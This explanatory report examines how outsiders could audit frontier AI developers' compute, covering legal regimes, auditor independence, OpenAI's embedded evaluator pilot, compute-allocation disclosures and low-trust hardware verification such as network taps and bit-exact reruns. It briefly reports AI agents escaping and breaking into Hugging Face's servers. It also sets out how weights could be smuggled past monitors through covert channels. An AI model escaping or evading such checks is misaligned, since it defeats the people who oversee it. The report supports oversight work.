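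These commitments imply that certain records will exist, including the timetable, the standards and the reports to the board. But none of the dated commitments specifies what an auditor may see or publish, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord also has no penalty for a false record. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that lied about its audit might still be liable under ordinary laws against fraud or misleading investors.

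California's SB 53 has been binding law since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years.

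SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit or give those assessors a right to see anything. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single level 2 audit to cost.

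The EU's rules go furthest. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a record of the computing used in training, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, keep the supporting documents for at least ten years and use independent outside evaluators. They don't need the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody qualified.

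The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. Neither SB 53 nor the accord gives a public body such a power. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That is a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million penalty, but only if someone can discover the lie, and the developer still supplies the figures in the documentation.

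The laws also cover different risks. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want to address the risk before AI auditing grows much further. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but an auditor that hopes for another contract or continued access to the company's models still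 has a reason to be lenient with its client.

A common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for this to work easily. An auditor that served all six signatories of the accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each. To meet the limit, it would need substantial work outside frontier AI.

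The shortage of experts creates a similar problem, since many of the people able to do this work hold shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. They also recommend separating auditing from consulting and setting waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

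In the longer term, they want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. They also called for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the company they audit. The accord's deadline for companies to hire their own auditors is the last day of that year.

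### What OpenAI's assessors may see

Who controls auditors' access can matter as much as who pays them. OpenAI offers the most detailed recent example. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-level access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

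Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, with OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience.

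The terms let the assessors see far more than a customer can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its engineers, "based on what each evaluation needs". This access is close to level 2 in depth but falls short in breadth, because each organisation is examining a narrow question about models, and none of the announced assignments is to account for OpenAI's chips or look for undisclosed models.

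The rules on publication are more restrictive. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. But it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo Research calls OpenAI's agreement to these disclosures an essential part of the pilot.

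Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access he had promised. Although no law required OpenAI to admit anyone, both criticisms seem fair. An employee can follow a suspicion from one project to the next, while an assessor has to ask OpenAI to extend the agreed limits.

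### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on talking to employees matter more because of a dispute that became public five weeks before the pilot. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The dispute partly concerns METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the escape of its AI agents in July. The agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

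Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that it fired them over safety or for speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not publicly identify the information.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate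 interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

Outsiders can't determine who is right from the public evidence. An employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while helping an auditor, and a company can use such a rule to punish someone for helping too much. To distinguish these cases, an outsider would need the disputed messages and the policy in force at the time, but OpenAI has published neither as part of its explanation.

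Whatever caused the dismissals, engineers now have reason to hesitate before answering an assessor's questions. That weakens auditing above level 1, which relies on interviews to check whether a company follows its written policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at level 4, rewards for revealing unaccounted computing. SB 53 already forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people within the company, but its list does not include outside auditors. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an assessor, agreed before the work begins, would protect both employees and the company's secrets.

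### The case for limits on access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see. Model weights are expensive to train but fit on a few disks, and each additional person with access is someone a spy could bribe or hack. An auditor that works for several rivals could reveal one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law limits who may read some of the data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information.

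Companies also want time to act on what auditors find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a company's safety claims were false, because customers would keep relying on those claims during the delay.

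The other argument for limits is that the people who built a system understand it best. Internal teams have worked with it for months and know which odd results matter, while an outside auditor with six weeks may misread a log or spend half the time learning the tools. Brundage and colleagues agree that expert judgement is necessary and scarce. They propose giving the company a chance to correct factual errors in a draft, and keeping its objections on file so that readers can see how the auditor answered them.

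In response to security concerns, Brundage and colleagues say that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. In a merger, a "clean team" may study confidential files in a closed environment but must stay out of any business decision that the information could influence. AI auditors could work the same way, on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, with the work divided so that few people see everything. Trusted execution environments could eventually help too, but they note that the trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

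They also doubt that expertise is enough when the experts' employer wants to release a product. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early, and close-knit teams may dismiss their own doubts. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how badly self-certification can fail when commercial pressure overrides safety. Outside testers have also found problems that insiders missed or had not fixed. The British and American government institutes identified safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them.

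Auditors have the stronger argument on whether they should get access at all. Security and confidentiality justify controlling how auditors work, for example by keeping them on site and searching what they take away, but they are weaker reasons for letting the company choose which questions auditors may ask. Even with on-site access, however, auditors rely on the developer's own logs, and a company willing to falsify those logs could hand over every file the auditors asked for and still deceive them.

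## Can a company's own compute logs be checked?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that proposes ways to slow AI development, suggested that companies open their computing logs to regular audits, a scheme it calls *verified compute allocation disclosure* (VCAD). Each company would report how it divides its computing among research, customers and other uses, and an outside auditor would check the report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the general case. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, describes how the scheme would work.

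Dean and Larsen intend the reports to support a policy of moving companies' computing away from *capabilities research*, the work that makes models more able, and towards customers and safety research. In a blog version with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

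### From the log to a published figure

The company begins by logging everything its chips do. Each entry gives the type of chip, the period and the number of GPU-hours the job used, one GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. The other fields depend on the work:

| Type of work | Who ran it | What they ran | Links to other activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | A named owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
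| Customers' use of models | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the traffic feeds into training |
| The company's own use of models | An access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Research jobs it launched, and whether it feeds into training |
| Monitoring | A named owner | Model, tokens, transcript | The jobs it monitors |

The log leaves out transcripts when a customer has chosen not to have data retained. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrative entries, an engineer spends 96,000 GPU-hours running train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9. The links let an auditor trace a research job back to the AI agent that launched it.

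The company then converts its various chips to a common unit, such as the work of one H100, adds up the hours, and sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers. The conversion can change the result. Suppose a company uses 50,000 H100s for customers and 50,000 newer chips for research. If each newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, research takes 71% of the computing, but it appears to take only 67% if the company counts each one as two H100s. There is no standard method for settling such questions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one openly available set of guidelines, written by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

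Dean and Larsen give an example of the resulting disclosure, and of how it might look after a company had moved computing away from capabilities research:

| Category | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Experiments on algorithms and data, training of more capable models, internal inference that supports this work | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic used for training | Answers that the company later trains on, directly or in paraphrase | 2% | 1% |
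| Other customer traffic | Everything else the company runs for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, so the total subject to a cap falls from 66% to 20%.

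The company publishes these figures, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If mislabelled projects made up 10% of the computing in this category, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If they made up 2%, the chance would be 45%. In either case, somebody would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

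Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect executives who might be liable for a false figure to check it more carefully themselves.

Finally, an auditor verifies the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the company divided the visible computing as it claimed and that it had no other computing that the auditor couldn't see.

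### Making the hours add up

An auditor can look for unlogged work by checking the log against the number of accelerators. Over a 14-day reporting period, 100,000 accelerators provide 33.6 million accelerator-hours. Suppose the logged jobs account for 31.9 million and the company reports 1.2 million as idle. That leaves 0.5 million hours, or 1.5% of the total, unexplained.

At the earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per accelerator, the missing hours amount to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The same gap in every period would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, which is twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a single model and a fifth of California's 10²⁶. If a company had a million accelerators and the same percentage gap, its missing compute over a year would exceed California's threshold as well.

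How much the gap matters depends on which hours are missing. If they are spread evenly, each chip is missing five hours, or about 21 minutes a day. Crashes and restarts might explain that, and scattered minutes would be of little use for a long training run. But the same total could mean that about 1,500 chips went unlogged for the whole two weeks, enough for a good deal of research. The auditor therefore needs hourly figures for each machine.

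The result also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The chip count can be compared with invoices and rental contracts, and less precisely with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing that five large developers use, including what they rent. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures might expose a large omission but are unlikely to expose one of 1.5%. Idle time needs its own check, perhaps against power readings, because a company with 100,000 accelerators could hide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for each percentage point of capacity it falsely reports as idle.

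Adding up the hours also doesn't show whether they were labeled correctly. If the company logged three million hours of capabilities research as safety research, the unexplained remainder would still be 0.5 million.

### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard. Suppose researchers find out why a model cheats on programming tests and train it to stop. The model is now more honest, but it may also be a better programmer, so the project counts under this rule.

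In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies reframe their work to avoid it. They note that counting everything an AI company does would meet both aims. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining computing for safety work and for serving customers, and customer access spreads power and information about what models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that advances capabilities. They leave out activities that need little computing, and if the boundaries prove too hard to judge, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development.

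Over-counting would force a company near its cap to give up some safety research too, while under-counting could defeat the policy. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing among capabilities, safety and customers. Among the fixed shares he tested, the developer loses little by committing to a safety share before knowing how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. A broad definition seems better for a cap, provided the company can appeal to the auditor over projects with a clear safety purpose.

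### How much error a slowdown could tolerate

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Dean and Larsen, however, judge their basic method "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", because a slowdown would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat.

Logs can be incomplete, and executives can lie about them. But Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified research and computing done elsewhere, partly because neither requires an explicit lie. Once a cap applies, staff have a reason to describe borderline projects as safety work, which makes the published share a worse guide to what the company is doing. Dean and Larsen propose that each report state explicitly that the company does not misclassify research or do computing elsewhere, which would at least make a breach easier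 to punish.

Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. This is a forecast, not an error rate measured in a trial. They also say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, so the 6% is best treated as a target for now.

Whether 6% would be good enough depends on the rule. Suppose it means 6% of a company's total computing. For a cap on research, the effect can be estimated from a model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

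software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a company cut its research share from 66% to 15% and nothing else changed, progress would fall to about 51% of its former rate. If it secretly kept the share at 21%, progress would fall to about 60%, so most of the slowdown would remain. The true slowdown might be larger in both cases, because some of the research labour now comes from AI systems, which also need computing power.

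In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing used to develop 36 algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps on computing alone were unlikely to slow such innovation much. If he is right, a company's logs could accurately show that it had obeyed a cap even as its algorithms kept improving quickly.

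A 6% error is probably too large for enforcing a ban on particular training runs. On 100,000 accelerators, it amounts to about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released this year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. The permitted error could therefore cover the training of a recent commercial model. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Smaller runs are harder to rule out, and a company that wanted to prove it had done none would need a stronger check, such as monitoring that does not rely on its own logs.

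### Do other pacing plans need such records?

Lifland claims that VCAD is crucial to nearly every plan for pacing AI that doesn't involve switching off the chips. He argues that a company could otherwise do whatever the plan forbids on computers that nobody effectively monitors. Even a plan that only requires safeguards has to restrict companies that lack them and ensure that the safeguards are running on all the relevant machines.

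The claim combines two requirements, a complete account of the computing and a classification of its purpose. Most of the plans need the first, but fewer need the second:

| Plan | What a verifier would have to know | Does it need labels for purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities research | The share of computing that goes to it | Yes |
| Approval before large training runs | That no chips are doing an unapproved run | No |
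| Delay before using new models for AI research | Which models do internal work, and whether it is AI research | Yes, unless the delay covers all internal work |
| Limit on pretraining loss | That the company has no undisclosed model beyond the limit | No |
| Moratorium on new data centres | That nobody is building one | No, and it needs no log either |

Lifland argues that if a rule delays only training runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. This "software overhang" could produce a sudden jump in capability when a run is approved, and others could steal the unused methods. Preventing the overhang means limiting research as well, and checking those limits requires labels.

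In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and lower is better. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but notes that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A company could therefore respect the loss limit and keep making its models more capable. To rule out a hidden model with lower loss, a verifier would still need an account of all the company's computing.

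The moratorium is an exception to Lifland's claim, since anyone can see a data centre being built. It would limit the growth of computing without requiring a company to disclose how it uses its chips. But a company could move its existing chips from serving customers to research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* describes moratoriums, taxes on tokens and six-month training pauses as unattractive on their own, and recommends a hard cap on research computing instead.

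A plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP) also involves reallocation, but only if automated AI research passes thresholds set in advance. Companies would then have incentives to move resources to uses such as inference and new applications. The plan would need much the same records as a permanent cap, at least after a threshold was crossed.

Some published disagreement is about the policy more than the records. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to stop companies from using their newest models internally. Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a cap on R&D compute is about as good or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects more broadly that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms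 are flawed. VCAD addresses part of this objection by defining something an auditor could count, but the resulting number depends on the disputed definition of capabilities research.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic had published some figures of this kind two months before the proposal. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing between July 13 and 20, and AI-driven research about 12%. The safety share is close to that in Dean and Larsen's example, where research takes 68% of all computing and non-capabilities research takes 4%, or about 6% of the research total, although the definitions may differ. But because Anthropic's figures are shares of its research computing, they would be the same whether research took 66% of all the company's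 computing or 15%, so they cannot show whether it would meet a cap.

Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor its computing figures, but it is less willing to publish them in full. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". It describes information about computing as commercially sensitive and says evaluators will see such material and share their conclusions.

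That is compatible with Lifland's proposal, which treats public disclosure as desirable but not necessary. Without public disclosure, rival companies would have to rely on the evaluators' conclusions, which would be more credible if the evaluators could test the logs against evidence that the company had not produced.

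## Can computing be recorded when neither side trusts the other's hardware?

A *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, could supply evidence that does not come from the company. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep trading records for regulators. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add them to any existing AI data centre, either on its external connections or on its internal network. An auditor checking a company could buy taps from an ordinary supplier, but if the United States and China were checking each other, they would first have to agree on who builds them.

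### Why rivals would not accept a common chip

The prover will fear that a tap built by the verifier secretly sends out model weights, and the verifier will fear that one built by the prover skips incriminating traffic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, advises against relying on a jointly designed chip to solve this problem. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

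The two sides could agree on a chip design and still be unable to confirm that the factory had followed it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no parts and leaves the layout as it was, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting nuclear weapons, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Trusted execution environments don't solve the problem, because both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. A new chip would also take years to reach data centres.

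Cankaya would instead have each side rely only on its own processors, and connect them with parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. The most important part is the *passive optical splitter*, which sends the same signal to both sides. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. It contains no electronics and runs no program, so an inspector can check it with a microscope. Another of these parts, the *data diode*, lets light through in only one direction.

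The system is meant for use against a *covert adversary*, a state that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a state has to evade the verifier every time it cheats, because a single detection would expose it. Cankaya also assumes that guards and sensors watch the building and that inspectors regularly examine randomly selected equipment. None of this would stop a state willing to break the agreement openly.

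### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request reaches a group of a few hundred accelerators through a cable fitted with the verifier's tap. The summary leaves through the same cable, mixed with other users' answers, file transfers and maintenance traffic. The tap hashes this stream in groups of packets. It can't be reprogrammed and doesn't separate out the request, which keeps it simple and gives hackers little to attack.

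A splitter on the tap's output fibre gives the prover a copy of the hashes. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap might still hide information in the timing or brightness of its light pulses, so the hashes pass through a repeater that the prover controls. The repeater converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at new times. The repeater could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original. Both sides store the hashes and their arrival times.

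The prover keeps the contract and the summary inside the data centre, along with a *manifest* that lists which hashes belong to which piece of work. The prover may give the verifier a short version, which shows only that a certain run of hashes covers an answer to a user. The private version contains the tokens and the details of how the chips produced them. The manifest is only the prover's claim until someone checks it.

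Months later, the verifier draws a random sample of hashes that includes some from the summary. It sends this sample as a challenge through a data diode into a sealed room in the prover's data centre. The room might hold only three racks of servers. The prover supplies the model, the technical details of the run and the data behind the hashes. Nothing confidential leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

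The room holds at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. They come from different supply chains and run different software, so one hidden flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. Splitters send each cluster the same inputs. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model on the contract and compares the new summary with the recorded one. It then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed, possibly with help from AI inspectors.

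If the three verdicts match, the result leaves the room and both sides receive the same copy. The result might be just a list of the hashes that passed, or of those that need investigating.

Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for even their owner to trust fully. Cankaya would put each party's accelerators under the control of a small, simple processor that the party does trust. This processor gives the accelerators the contract but withholds the recorded summary, so a sabotaged accelerator can't return the expected answer without doing the work.

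Requiring all three verdicts to match protects the prover's secrets and stops one corrupted cluster from issuing a false verdict, but it also lets one cluster block a true verdict. If the prover's cluster returned "compliant" while the other two found a breach, no verdict would leave the room, and the mismatch would trigger an investigation. Cankaya does not specify what the investigation would involve. A software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray could also cause a mismatch. The parties would therefore have to test the system together to learn how often it fails by accident, and agree in advance on how many failures are suspicious.

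### A gateway with no trusted processor

Cankaya and colleagues presented a more detailed design for the tap, the *Secure Gateway Device*, at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The device has to fingerprint all traffic into and out of the data centre, let each side check the other's components, work at existing sites that have 100,000 or more accelerators, and process millions of packets a second with little delay.

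Hashing the traffic is not enough, because the sender of a packet can choose some of the values in its header and could use them to carry a message. The device overwrites these values. Some of the new ones have to be random for ordinary network security, but if either side picked them, that side could hide a message in them. The device therefore uses a *coin-flip protocol*:

1. Each side's equipment picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it.
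2. Both reveal their numbers.
3. The device combines the two numbers to get the value it will use.

Neither side can control the result, because each must commit to its number before seeing the other's. Both can use splitters to check that the device used the agreed values. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries less information.

The design assumes that the data centre mainly answers outside customers' requests, that the prover keeps everything the device has hashed, and that information can leave the building only through the monitored cables. It doesn't limit information hidden in incoming requests, which users can word however they like. The assumption about the cables may be the hardest to meet, because radio signals and power lines can also carry information. In the *System Overview*, Cankaya considers it much more realistic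 to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them.

A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit a second. That is slow enough to protect the weights, but a short description of a new training method could get out in minutes. The sealed room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the site because it contains the verifier's programmable equipment alongside the prover's secrets.

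Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the salaries. They calculate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would send out about 40 gigabytes a second if it did nothing but answer users, and that hashing circuits occupying 13% of a roughly $4,000 reprogrammable chip could process that output. Their Python simulation ran at 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow, although commercial equipment already performs similar tasks at high speed. They had not built the device when they published the design, and they left the sealed room and building security to others.

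### Why a rerun has to match exactly

Rerunning the model on the contract should produce the same summary, but AI software doesn't normally guarantee this. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

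An accelerator splits long sums among many small circuits. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is processing together. Splitting a sum differently can slightly change the total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

If a verifier accepts near matches, the prover can hide information in its choice of outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through with the best approximate checks. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is answering requests and that the prover controls every answer. Even so, they consider it by far the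 largest remaining leak through the device. Inexact reruns would also make the three clusters in the sealed room disagree when nobody had cheated.

One remedy is to record how the chips did the arithmetic. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the outputs of several types of Nvidia chip exactly, using only software. The *System Overview* lists what the prover has to log for this to work:

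- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the work was divided among chips;
- the software versions;
- the number of requests in each batch.

Only the last item, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. The prover doesn't have to use slower settings, but its software must avoid certain operations whose order varies unpredictably. Checking takes most of the extra computation, and Cankaya's emulator, which is used for it, is still an unoptimised proof of concept. The more samples the verifier wants to check, the faster the emulator must be.

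Alternatively, the prover can use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published such software for a frontier model and reported little loss of speed. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has reported a loss of about 5%. *EigenAI* (2026) applies the idea to a service that accepts answers by default and reruns the computation if someone disputes them. The service uses only one type of chip for each request and fixes the software versions and the chips' clock speed. A frontier developer with several generations of chips might find these rules more burdensome than keeping a log.

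Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (November 2026) uses this property to make different machines produce identical outputs. It demonstrates only that honestly operated machines agree with a reference program. Checking a dishonest operator would also require rules for choosing samples, commitments to the intermediate results and a clear account of how the operator could cheat, and the paper provides none of these.

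After an exact match, someone still has to decide whether the program was allowed. This is simple if the agreement lists the approved weights and code, but much harder if the prover may run any program that doesn't count as training.

### Making secret training slow

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes how the United States and China could slow AI development together. It would convert data centres to run only inference, and would combine taps and reruns with cruder methods that don't require anyone to examine the prover's work.

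One such method is to limit how fast the machines can exchange data. During training, racks of accelerators regularly send each other updates to the weights, which can be as big as the model itself. Answering users in text requires sending far less data. Under Plan A, engineers would remove the fast network that connects the racks and cap the speed of the remaining one. An update to a trillion weights, at one byte each, is one terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. An ordinary training step might take ten seconds.

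The limit is weaker than that comparison suggests, because some training methods compress their updates and send them only occasionally. If the compression and timing used for one public model with 72 billion weights also worked for a model with a trillion, a rack would need about 50 minutes to send the results of five minutes' work. The limit would then slow training only about tenfold. Nobody knows whether such methods would work at the frontier, because the public model used 20 groups of machines and a frontier data centre might need thousands. The limit would also interfere with legitimate uses that involve a lot of data, such as generating video.

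Regular memory wipes could make the limit more effective by erasing secret progress before a rack has time to send it. The verifier needs proof that the prover wiped the memory. In the method Amodo Design tested, the verifier sends a starting number from which the machine computes enough data to fill its whole memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each reply. If the machine kept something else in memory, some of the required data would be missing.

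The prover could try to recompute the missing data on demand, so Amodo Design makes this take longer than the verifier allows for a reply. In its test, the verifier allowed one millisecond, in which the processor could perform about 40,900 hashes. Each value the verifier might request took at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

According to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, a test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk using the method. Tests on Nvidia H200 chips suggest that erasing the working memory of a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Amodo Design corrected its timings after finding that its first calculation had left out part of the security requirement.

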